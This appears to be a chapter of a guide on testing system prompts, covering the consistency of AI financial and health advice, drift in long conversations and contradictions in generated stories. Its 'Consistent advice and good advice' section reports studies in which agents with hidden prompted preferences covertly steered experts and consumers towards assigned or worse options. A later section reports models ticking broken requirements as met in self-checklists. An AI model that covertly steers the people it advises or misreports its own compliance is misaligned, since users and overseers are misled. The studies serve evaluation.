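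The developer can run the same test on her own cases, adding "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man" to otherwise identical messages. If the label changes the advice, she can add a line telling the adviser to disregard gender and rerun the cases to see whether it works.

Differences in advice that come from what users write are harder to judge, because some are reasonable. In the same study, the model recommended more saving and fewer stocks when requests mentioned worries about the economy, which is broadly what economic theory suggests. A bank customer who says she may lose her job probably should keep more cash than one who doesn't. The developer has to decide which details should affect the advice before counting a difference as a fault.

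Differences in style, such as spelling or politeness, should not change the advice. She can test whether they do by rewriting each customer's facts as a formal question, a hurried text message and a long story. If the advice differs, the most promising revision is to make the adviser collect the same facts from everyone. Line 2 already does this for debts, and she could extend it to how soon the customer needs the money.

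### The financial advice audit

A customer may also answer the same question differently at different times. Investment advisers usually ask how much risk a client is willing to take. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used a survey in which the same American households answered this question in 2007 and 2009, choosing from four options that ranged from "substantial financial risks" to none. In the 3,712 households where the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time.

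The researchers drew 800 of the survey's households and wrote two profiles for each. Both gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets as of 2007, and differed only in whether they included the 2007 or the 2009 answer about risk. One profile, for example, described a 46-year-old with an income of $43,000 and $37,000 in financial assets who was willing to take average risks for average returns. Seven models then recommended what percentage of each household's financial assets to hold in stocks. For the first 200 households, the researchers sent every prompt twice to measure how much the advice varied when the prompt stayed the same.

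| Model | Average change between the two answers (points) | Average change if the household's answer differed | Average change when the same prompt was sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
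| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The first column is lower than the second because it includes the households that gave the same answer both times. The advice moved by 20 points or more for 23% to 35% of all households, depending on the model. For the 46-year-old, 20 points would be $7,400. Sampling can't explain this, since repeating a prompt moved the advice far less, and a rerun at a temperature of zero made no detectable difference.

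Rewording the prompt didn't help either. Bakshi and colleagues tried three changes on 100 of the households: adding a system prompt that said the adviser must act in the client's best interest, having clients describe themselves in the first person, and asking for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. These changed a model's average swing by between −1.4 and +2.5 points. Only the first change used a system prompt, so this is a limited test of what a developer could do with one. But many developers would first try a general instruction like acting in the client's best interest, and with it the swings ranged from 13.4 to 19.2 points, compared with 11.8 to 18.2 with the original prompt.

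The swings also differed by age, which a developer who looked only at the overall average would miss. The advice moved by an average of 20.4 points for clients under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 or over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also reacted more strongly when they did.

### How much the advice should move

Some of this change is legitimate, because a financial crisis struck between the two interviews and some people had probably become more cautious. Even without a crisis, advice should depend to some extent on how much risk the client will accept, but it is harder to decide how much weight a single unreliable answer deserves.

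Bakshi and colleagues took a standard from the theory of psychological testing. It treats the client's answer, x, as a true attitude plus random noise, and starts from m, the attitude that the client's age, income and other facts would predict. The best estimate of the true attitude lies between the two:

estimate = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers, which was 0.47, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the facts predict, which was 0.21. So λ is 0.26 / 0.79, or 0.33. If the facts predict level 2 on the four-level scale and the client picks level 3, the best estimate is 2.33, so an adviser that uses level 3 moves about three times as far from the prediction as it should.

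By this standard, the models' advice swung 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should. These ratios are much less certain than the size of the swings. To find out how each model would treat a true attitude, the researchers told it that answers to the question were very reliable, but a model might ignore that or overreact to it. They also assumed that the change between 2007 and 2009 was noise. If the answers were much more reliable, with a ρ of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice would swing about as much as it should, and the other six models' advice 1.3 to 1.5 times as much.

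A second set of data makes the crisis less of a concern. In a study in Basel and Berlin, 171 people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and again six months later, with no crisis in between. Changing only that rating moved the models' advice by 11.2 to 17.7 points on average, about as much as with the first set.

Bakshi and colleagues don't claim to know the right share of stocks for anyone. They also don't claim that the models are worse than human advisers, who also rely on what clients say about risk. They didn't measure whether anyone lost money, and they tested only single requests in English, whereas a real adviser might have a conversation.

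### Three attempts at a fix

The simplest fix was a line in the prompt warning that answers to the risk question "are not very reliable", since about four in ten people choose differently a couple of years later. This reduced the average swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the models, but by only 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. It did so largely by moving recommendations for all clients towards the middle. For clients who refused all risk, the average recommended share of assets in stocks rose from 4% to 22%. That might be an improvement for a client who ticked the wrong box, but it overrules a clear instruction from a client who meant it.

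The second attempt gave the models extra information, the client's answers to three questions about particular investments. The researchers tested this on the people from Basel and Berlin. For six models, the swing fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points, but the differences between clients shrank about as much. An adviser that recommended 50% stocks to everybody would have no swing but would be useless as a personal adviser. A developer who measures how far the advice moves for one person should therefore also measure how much it differs between people, and track the ratio of the two.

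In the third attempt, the adviser asked the client about the change. Bakshi and colleagues gave the models 200 of the American households, with the 2007 answer shown as the client's previous one, and wrote three scripts for each:

- The client repeats the previous answer and confirms that nothing has changed.
- The client gives an answer one level away and, when asked, says it was a mistake.
- The client gives that same new answer and, when asked, says the change is deliberate.

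A good adviser would leave its recommendation alone after a mistake and change it after a deliberate switch. These are the averages for the seven models:

| What the model received | Change in advice after a mistaken answer (points) | Response to a deliberate change, compared with no fix |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers only | 33.5 | 100% |
| The two answers and the warning | 17.8 | 52% |
| The two answers, one question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 112% |

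If no one asks the client about a changed answer, the model receives the same text whether the change was a mistake or deliberate. No instruction can make it treat the two cases differently, so a line in the system prompt that halves its response to mistakes will also halve its response to real changes. Once the client explains the new answer, the model has information that can help it tell the cases apart. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, which suggests that the information mattered more than the dialogue.

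The question met all but one of the success criteria the researchers had set in advance. It missed one because Claude Sonnet 5.5 recommended 2.8 points less in stocks to clients whose answer hadn't changed, which was slightly too large a shift to pass. The conditions were also as favourable as possible. The researchers supplied the question, so the models didn't have to notice that one was needed, and every scripted client replied clearly, whereas a real customer might say "not sure, somewhere in the middle I suppose".

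The bank's developer could add this line: "If a customer's answer about risk differs from the one on record, ask which is right before you recommend anything." She would then need to test whether the adviser asks when it should, whether it asks when it doesn't need to, and how it handles a vague reply. Her test set also needs both customers who have made mistakes and customers who haven't, because the warning line would look like a success if all of them had made mistakes. Such tests are cheap. Bakshi and colleagues paid about $64 in fees for the 29,750 requests in this part of their work.

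### Stored memory

The previous answer in that experiment is a simple form of stored memory, and it had little effect by itself. The models received both answers but based their advice on the new one. Storing what a client said last year therefore doesn't guarantee more consistent advice. Bakshi and colleagues suggest averaging a returning client's past answers, which should cancel some of the noise, but they haven't tested this.

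The bank's adviser has the opposite problem if it trusts an old note too much. Suppose its memory contains a note from March that a customer owes £2,000 on a credit card. She may have paid it off in June. To test for this, the developer can send the message "Where should I put £5,000?" with no stored note and with two different notes, and also try a message that contradicts the note about the card:

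| Stored note | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|
| None | Ask about debts |
| "March: owes £2,000 on a credit card" | Check that this is still true, then put the card first |
| The same note, but the message adds "I've cleared my card" | Follow the message |
| "Asked about holiday insurance" | Ask about debts, exactly as with no note |

The developer can use the prompt to tell the adviser to check old facts with the customer, but the prompt can't control which facts the product stores or how accurately it records them, so the developer has to test the product's memory separately. Much of the evidence on advice comes from tests without memory. Choukhmane and colleagues, for instance, sent each request with no record of earlier ones, so their results may not hold for customers with a long history.

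### Health advice

The same kind of test works on a product whose system prompt the tester can't see. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises people on how urgently they need medical care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 30 scenarios written by clinicians. Each scenario had two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood results. The study ran each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as a lack of transport, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. Three doctors set the correct level of urgency for every case, from staying at home to going straight to an emergency department.

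In half of the cases, two neighbouring levels of urgency were both reasonable. For these, a reassuring remark from family or friends raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Almost all of the shifted recommendations were still medically acceptable, and only slightly more than half of the shifts were towards less urgent care.

The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but their test was too small to rule one out. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. An uneven result in a single case is weak evidence of bias, because a few will occur by chance among dozens of cases. For example, for a young man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, the recommendation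 was not urgent enough in four of eight replies when he was described as Black and one of eight when he was described as white. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 28% of the time.

A much clearer difference appeared in the case of a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the message contained only his symptoms, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 replies. When the message also included normal blood results, the banner appeared in none of 16 replies, even though the results had no bearing on his risk of suicide. A developer who compared only the text of the replies would have missed this difference.

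The most serious failures were largely consistent. In 33 of 64 replies to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to hospital at once. Of those 33 replies, 28 concerned a severe asthma attack, so the overall rate depends heavily on one condition. ChatGPT Health got that scenario wrong in 28 of 32 replies, which means a patient with that kind of attack would probably have got the same bad advice however often they asked. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of the 128 replies understated the urgency.

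Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, measured consistency and quality separately. They asked three chatbots the same 150 questions about breathing problems in early July 2026 and again about ten days later, each time in a new conversation. Without knowing which chatbot had written each answer, doctors graded the answers, then judged whether a chatbot's two answers to a question would lead a patient to do the same thing.

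| Chatbot | Consistent pairs | Acceptable first answers | Acceptable first answers to high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 88.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.3% | 81.3% | 68% |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.7% | 74.0% | 58% |

The more consistent chatbots also gave better answers here, unlike in the study of security advice, where Llama 4 was the most consistent and the least accurate. But even the best one, ChatGPT-5.5, repeated some of its mistakes. It gave 18 unacceptable first answers and had only nine inconsistent pairs, so the second answer would have led at least nine of those 18 patients to do the same thing as the first. High-risk questions, where a mistake could delay emergency care, had the lowest share of acceptable answers.

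Xiao and colleagues turned off memory where they could, but they couldn't see the chatbots' system prompts or settings, or tell whether a company had changed something between the two rounds. They therefore don't attribute the inconsistent pairs to sampling alone. The bank's developer has an advantage because she controls the prompt and most of the settings.

### Consistent advice and good advice

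An adviser can treat every customer alike and still be biased towards one product. Suppose the bank adds a line to the system prompt that favours its fixed-rate account whenever an instant-access account would be just as suitable. Comparing the advice given to different customers would not reveal the bias, because it would apply to all of them equally.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how strong such a nudge can be. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional data analysts work with an AI agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. One decision, as Turner (2026) describes it in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent.

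For each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, and a hidden system prompt instructed it to argue for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the prompt also instructed the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference.

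Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents its trial as a test of whether experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an agent. The experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they later explained their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent, though 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

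Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were reasonable. The agent's effect on the final decision, whether to expand or end the programme, was less certain. Its preference there was also random and shifted the recommendation by 17 points, but a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.069). In an analysis the researchers describe as exploratory, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the analysts had started, which is a minor weakness given the size of the main effect.

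If experts rarely notice a hidden preference, bank customers probably won't either, and asking them whether the advice was helpful won't reveal it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Two of the three advisers had a hidden aim to promote a worse option. In the financial decisions, they shifted people's preferences towards that option by up to 38 points, yet 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called them helpful.

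The developer can look for a hidden preference by writing questions that have two defensible answers, such as whether a customer with a steady job needs three or six months' spending in reserve. She runs them with and without each line of the prompt and counts how often the adviser recommends each option. With line 3 included, the adviser will recommend three months to nearly every customer. That may be a sensible policy, but someone at the bank should have chosen it deliberately, and a consistency test can't show whether anyone did.

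## Testing long conversations and generated stories

Most tests of a system prompt judge single replies, but the whaling story can run for fifty turns or more, and one line of speech from Pruitt, the silent cook, spoils it even on turn 38. If the narrator keeps him silent in 99% of turns and its failures are independent, the chance that a 50-turn story contains no breach is 0.99^50, or 61%, so about two players in five will see him speak. For 95% of stories to contain no breach, the narrator would have to keep him silent in 99.9% of turns. To support that figure, the developer would need about 3,000 turns without a failure, drawn from many different stories.

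Failures can cluster across turns, as they can across rules, so the true share of stories with no breach could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. The failure rate can also change as a story gets longer, which is a bigger problem for anyone who tests only the opening turns. If the rate starts at 1% and climbs steadily to 5% by turn 50, only 22% of stories finish without a breach. Researchers call this weakening of adherence "drift".

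### Drift over fifty turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. Its rules were ones people had actually given to chatbots, such as to avoid pronouns or to make every reply snarky. Simulated users with different jobs and interests gave the models these rules and asked everyday questions. A judge model checked each reply against every rule in force at that point. Of the eleven models tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best.

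| How the rules arrived | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, then two more | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

Some of the 63% arises because a reply has to satisfy three rules at the end of the conversation and only one at the beginning. But accuracy after the third rule was added was also lower than in conversations that started with all three. Models seem to have more trouble following rules when they are added during a conversation than when they are given together at the start.

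In other conversations, the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level each time, then fell faster than it had at the start. A developer would want a test that restates the old rule, but this one still shows that a long history doesn't stop a model from following a recent instruction.

In a separate check, the judge wrongly failed about 12% of replies that followed the rules, so the true accuracy was probably higher throughout, but a constant error can't produce a decline. Old text dropping out of the models' input can't fully explain the decline either, because average accuracy still fell by 27% in the conversations with random changes, where the rules in force were never more than 15 turns old.

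### Rules that a model can recite and still break

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether drift happens because models lose track of their instructions. Seven models wrote plans for 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm requirements. In some conversations, the user said only "Continue." for several turns. In others, the user kept pressing for improvements, with messages such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, the model was asked to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation.

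The models restated the requirements with 97.3% accuracy, yet many of the plans no longer met them. The share of pressured conversations that ended this way ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

Claude Opus rated 91% of these failures as mild, stretching a requirement rather than breaking it. Human raters were stricter than the judge. They found a clear violation in 36.6% of the pressured plans they read, compared with 7.7% of plans written in a single turn.

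The prompts asked for a checklist of requirements at the end. Five of the models listed 229 requirements that their plans had departed from, marking 223 as met and none as broken. A developer who adds "make sure you have followed every rule" to a prompt may therefore get the same failures, along with a checklist that marks the rules as followed. Asking the savings adviser to recite its rules on turn 10 would be an equally poor test. It would be better to have a test customer say "come on, just tell me which fund you'd pick" three times in a row.

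### Attention, competing text and pressure

A language model computes how much each earlier token should influence the next one, a calculation known as attention. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, review the theory that the system prompt gets less of this attention as the conversation grows. Kruthof's recall test doesn't rule that out, because a direct question about the rules draws the model's attention back to them, whereas a request for a better plan doesn't. But the conversations filled at most 6.3% of the text that the models could take in, and the failures came early, whereas fading attention should work more gradually. For Gemini Flash-Lite, the share of plans that missed a requirement was 42.1% after one pressured turn, 78.9% after two and 86.8% after five.

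The conversation after the system prompt also influences the model, including the model's own replies. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Two copies of the same model settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's style, though not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The effect of earlier text would also explain why accuracy in the fifty-turn tests fell faster after each new rule, since later rules had to compete with a longer history.

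Pressure from the user caused much of the drop in adherence in the research plans. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence averaged 3.77 for plans written in one turn, 3.66 when the user only said "Continue." and 3.45 under pressure. The extra turns account for at most a third of the drop, because a stricter judge scored some of the "Continue." conversations and may have lowered their average. However, accuracy also fell in the fifty-turn tests, where the simulated users never argued with the model.

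Pressure probably matters more in short conversations, and competing text in long ones. Fading attention is hard to tell apart from competing text because both get worse with length. The narrator's developer can run the same 40-turn story with a cooperative player and a pushy one, then repeat both with the rules copied in just before the last message. The results can guide her revisions without settling the theory. If only the pushy player causes failures, she should work on how the narrator refuses. If copying the rules prevents the failures, the rules' original position was at least part of the problem.

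Reminders help some models more than others. In some of the pressured conversations, Kruthof had the model review the brief after the second and fourth turns. For Qwen3 235B, this cut the share of plans that missed a requirement from 55.4% to 36.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less, from 98.7% to 86.8%, and Llama, Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemini Pro hardly changed.

### What goes wrong in long stories

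A story can follow every line of its system prompt and still contradict itself. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorted such contradictions into five types and tested for them with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) extended the test to 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. The rates below are for GPT-5.6 Luna near the end of stories of that length, writing from an outline and a summary of the earlier chapters. The examples are invented.

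| Type | Example | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | The ship leaves the Pacific on Monday and docks in Nantucket on Wednesday | 3.54 |
| Facts and details | The mate's scar moves from his left cheek to his right | 2.74 |
| Character | The captain has no memory of the mutiny he put down | 1.48 |
| World rules | A ship with no engine travels straight into the wind | 1.30 |
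| Narrative style | The narrator slips from "you" to "I" | 0.30 |

More than half of the timeline figure comes from plot threads that the story never resolves. The judge counted these threads over the whole novel but counted other errors only over roughly the last 10,000 words, so the figure is too high.

The measured error rate depends heavily on who is checking. Li and colleagues found only 0.1 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5 and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For DOME, a story-writing program tested in both studies, they found 1.0 errors per 10,000 words, while Wan and Chen found between 6.9 and 9.6. Both studies counted errors in the same way but ran DOME on different models. Li and colleagues' checker missed 45% of 1,000 errors that the researchers had planted, and two professional novelists who read the same stories missed 83%. Wan and Chen's judge caught all 120 of the contradictions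 they planted, but it also reported a contradiction in a quarter of control passages that had none of that kind, and it often counted one error several times. A developer should therefore use the same judge to compare prompts and give little weight to a rate on its own.

A judge probably can't list every contradiction in a whole novel. When Wan and Chen had a judge read complete stories, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in 20,000 words, 6.8 in 50,000 and 9.3 in 100,000, so the 100,000-word stories had half as many reported contradictions per page as the 20,000-word ones. In their main tests, the judge therefore reported only contradictions that appeared in the last 10,000 words or so, using everything earlier as evidence. The whaling story's developer can do the same with the last ten turns of stories that run for 20, 50 and 100 turns.

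Her test stories also have to be long enough for the errors to appear. Li and colleagues found that geographical contradictions appeared an average of 31% of the story's length after the fact they contradicted, and errors about dates 30%. In a 50-turn story, that is about 15 turns. Slips in perspective had an average gap of only 5%, so a much shorter test would catch most of them.

### Stories with a player

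A story is harder to keep consistent when a player takes part, because the narrator has to respond to actions the developer didn't plan. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned the plots of 100 films into interactive stories. One model narrated while another played a character and tried to disrupt the plot, for example by accusing a suspect before there was any evidence. A third model kept a list of established facts and ended the story at the first confirmed contradiction, broken plot rule or ignored action.

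GPT-5.2, the best of the six narrators, completed 20 turns without such a failure in 42% of its stories. A narrator with a constant 95.8% chance of passing each turn would get the same result, but its stories would last 23 turns on average. GPT-5.2's lasted 33, so some stories must have been much easier to continue without a failure than others. A developer who tests a single opening 50 times might have picked an easy one.

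Factual contradictions were the most common failure, appearing in 40% to 68% of stories depending on the narrator. In one, a character standing on a bridge was suddenly in a doorway. Other narrators revealed a villain too early or undid something the player had done. In one story, the player set off a self-destruct sequence and the narrator continued the story as if it hadn't happened. A list of facts about the world won't catch such a failure unless it also includes the player's actions.

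With a cooperative player instead of a hostile one, GPT-4o mini's stories lasted 46 turns on average, up from 22, and 19 of the 100 reached the 100-turn limit, up from three. The other 81 still ended in a failure, so the player's hostility explained only some of the failures. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o mini and should last longer, but a developer would need to measure how much longer in her own story.

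### Changes in the narrator's voice

Sudden slips in voice were the rarest type of error in the novels, but a judge model checking for pairs of contradictory passages can miss a voice that changes gradually. Leins and colleagues measured gradual change in conversations where a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with four models. After every four turns, four judge models without access to the role's instructions rated the student's latest messages on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

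In some conversations, the researchers inserted text before some of the student's replies, either the full description of the character or a two-sentence reminder to follow it. They did this on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved too far from its starting point. In a final version, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a specific correction.

| Text inserted | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
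|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when the score had moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when the score had moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when the score had moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after the eighth turn, when the insertions could start to have an effect. Without them, the character had nearly disappeared by the end. Waiting for signs of drift was not clearly better overall than following a fixed schedule (p = 0.77). Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than the short reminder (p = 0.008), and the specific correction worked far better than either.

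The 87% probably overstates what such corrections would achieve elsewhere, because the model that wrote them had the ratings for the same 18 symptoms on which the researchers then scored the conversations. The benefit of repeating the description also faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over the intervals that included a repetition and fell by 5.2 over those that didn't, although the second figure includes the early decline before the first repetition. Five repetitions were only slightly better than three.

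The narrator's developer could repeat her five lines on a fixed schedule and leave out the drift detector. If she does use a detector, its message to the narrator should specify what to correct: "The last four turns were in the past tense, and two of them described the surgeon's fear. Return to the present tense and leave his feelings to the player." To measure the effect, she can have a judge rate the voice in turns 1–10 and turns 41–50 without knowing which is which.

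### The return of Amos Tull

A repeated instruction can't supply a missing fact. Suppose the ship's barrel-maker, Amos Tull, dies of fever on turn 9. On turn 31 the player needs a splint, and the narrator has Tull carve one. The developer finds this in a test and adds a sixth line to the prompt: "Characters who have died never return, except in dreams or memories." She reruns turn 31 ten times from the stored history, and Tull stays dead in all ten.

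Two weeks later, Tull reappears at turn 70 of a player's story, although he died earlier in it. The software has cut the oldest turns to keep the input short, and the account of his death went with them. The only remaining mentions of him are a remark on turn 44 about "Tull's tools" and the player's latest message, which asks him to mend a cask.

| | Turn 31, old prompt | Turn 31, new prompt | Turn 70, new prompt | Turn 70, new prompt and story record |
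|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the prompt forbid the dead to return? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the input include Tull's death? | Yes, 22 turns back | Yes, 22 turns back | No | Yes, next to the player's message |
| Likely result | Tull returns | Tull stays dead | Tull returns | Tull stays dead |

The new line about dead characters didn't fail on turn 70, because nothing in the model's input showed that Tull was dead. Similarly, no warning could help the adviser in the risk experiment recognise a mistaken answer until somebody asked the client. The developer could add "Amos Tull is dead" to the system prompt, but then he would be dead in every other player's story too.

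Her test also had a weakness, because the model had written its earlier turns in the stored history under the old prompt. Rerunning one turn from that history takes little compute and suits a quick check. Before she releases the new prompt, she needs to generate complete new stories with it, including some long enough for the software to cut the beginning.

The fourth column relies on a story record, a list of facts that a program stores outside the model. After each turn, the program calls a model to extract what has changed. Before the next turn, it inserts the current entries, such as "Amos Tull, cooper: died of fever on turn 9, buried at sea", into the input. With that line next to the player's message, the narrator will probably describe an empty berth and an unmended cask. The record doesn't guarantee this, because the entry is only input.

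The record can also be wrong. If the surgeon dreams of Tull on turn 22, the model call that updates the record might mark Tull as alive, and from then on the record would cause the error it should prevent. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) attributes the contradictions that accumulate in AI-run game worlds to unchecked updates like this, and proposes storing the world in structured files. In Ma and colleagues' test, new facts enter the list only if the reply has passed a check for contradictions, and old facts stay on file, marked as no longer true. The whaling program could reject any update that brings a dead character back to life.

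Some facts also need a note of when they are revealed and who knows them. The surgeon shouldn't learn who stole the laudanum before the story reveals it, even though the narrator has to keep track of the thief. *Narrative World Model* (2026) describes a record, with a version for each chapter, that tracks who knows what, the order in which secrets come out, and which promises to the reader have been fulfilled.

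### Summaries and story records compared

Many products instead use a rolling summary, which a model rewrites as the story goes on. Wan and Chen compared the rolling summary with the story record on stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. Both methods used the same outline, and neither put the text of earlier chapters in the prompt for the next one. The story record listed the current state of each character, important past events, and promises that the plot still had to keep. The model using the record could also search and reread earlier chapters and correct mistakes in them.

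| Length in words | DeepSeek V4 Flash, summary | DeepSeek V4 Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

For the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the record made no difference in the shortest stories but cut errors per 10,000 words by 23% in the longest. It cut DeepSeek's errors by 39% at that length. DeepSeek improved most on details that a record stores word for word. Its confused names fell from 0.75 to 0.19 per 10,000 words, and its mismatched descriptions of people fell from 1.32 to 0.65.

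A summary loses such details because the model keeps rewriting it, whereas a record entry stays the same until something replaces it. The longest stories had 40 chapters, so a fact from the first chapter had to survive 39 rewrites of the summary to reach the last chapter. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of keeping the fact, it would still be there only 68% of the time.

A summary can also introduce errors. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) counted one kind of plot hole, a statement that the rest of the story implies is false. Its detector found these over 50% more often in models' summaries of human stories than in the originals, and over 100% more often in models' modern retellings. The detector made mistakes and the models are now old, so the percentages are rough. But a developer who uses summaries should test them separately from the narrator, by checking whether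 ten important facts from the story are still present and correct.

Ma and colleagues found another drawback when they gave GPT-4o mini a memory system that condenses earlier events. The share of stories with a broken plot rule fell from 26% to 4%, but the share in which the narrator ignored the player's action rose from 13% to 38%. They suspect that the condensed version lost the details of what the player had done. Part of the rise may have occurred simply because each story ended at its first failure, so stories that no longer broke a plot rule had more time to fail in another way. The share with a factual contradiction barely changed, from 60% to 59%.

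The story record accounts for only part of the improvement in Wan and Chen's results. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek, there were 10.9 errors per 10,000 words with the summary and 8.4 with the full system. There were 9.8 with the record but no tools to look up or correct earlier chapters, and 9.4 with those tools but no record, so each part alone gave roughly half of the improvement. The stories had no player, so the size of the gain may not carry over to an interactive narrator.

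By the end of one 110,700-word novel, the record had grown to 18,500 words, a sixth of the story's length. If the whaling story's record grows at the same rate, it will reach nearly 1,200 words by turn 50. The model rereads the story so far on every turn, which adds up to about 170,000 words over 50 turns. Including the record would add about 17% to that, while repeating the 60-word system prompt before every reply would add less than 2%. In the novels, the record cost no more than the summary ($1.32 per story compared with $1.39 at the longest length, using DeepSeek), because the summary needed so much rewriting.

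Neither the record nor the summary noticeably reduced quality as the stories grew. At 100,000 words, the judge gave GPT-5.6 Luna's writing 9.24 out of 10 with the record and 9.06 with the summary. But a score for one story can't show whether the method makes different stories more alike, and the comparison didn't cover two risks to variety. Repeating "End each turn at a moment when the surgeon has to act" 50 times might well produce 50 turns with the same rhythm. A record can also reduce variety if the developer fills it with the same cast and secrets for every player.

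### The same story for every reader

A player who sees only one story cannot tell that everyone else got the same one. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories from an online forum for writing prompts. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The most capable models tended towards a generic plot, so their stories resembled individual human stories but lacked the range of the human stories as a whole.

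Some of the repetition involves particular words. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, all names, places or professions. The training data doesn't seem to explain this, since only 3.9% of the stories used in the later stages of training one of the models, OLMo 3, contained any of the words. The paper tentatively suggests that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content pushes them towards a few safe choices.

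Plots converge as well as names. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), popular Chinese models continued novels in very similar ways, often with a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which AI help improved individual stories but made them more alike. A developer who reads stories one at a time could easily approve a prompt revision that has the same effect.

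D K and Hatzel tried telling the models what to avoid and raising the temperature, but neither made much difference. Adding "be original" or "no lighthouses" to a system prompt is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

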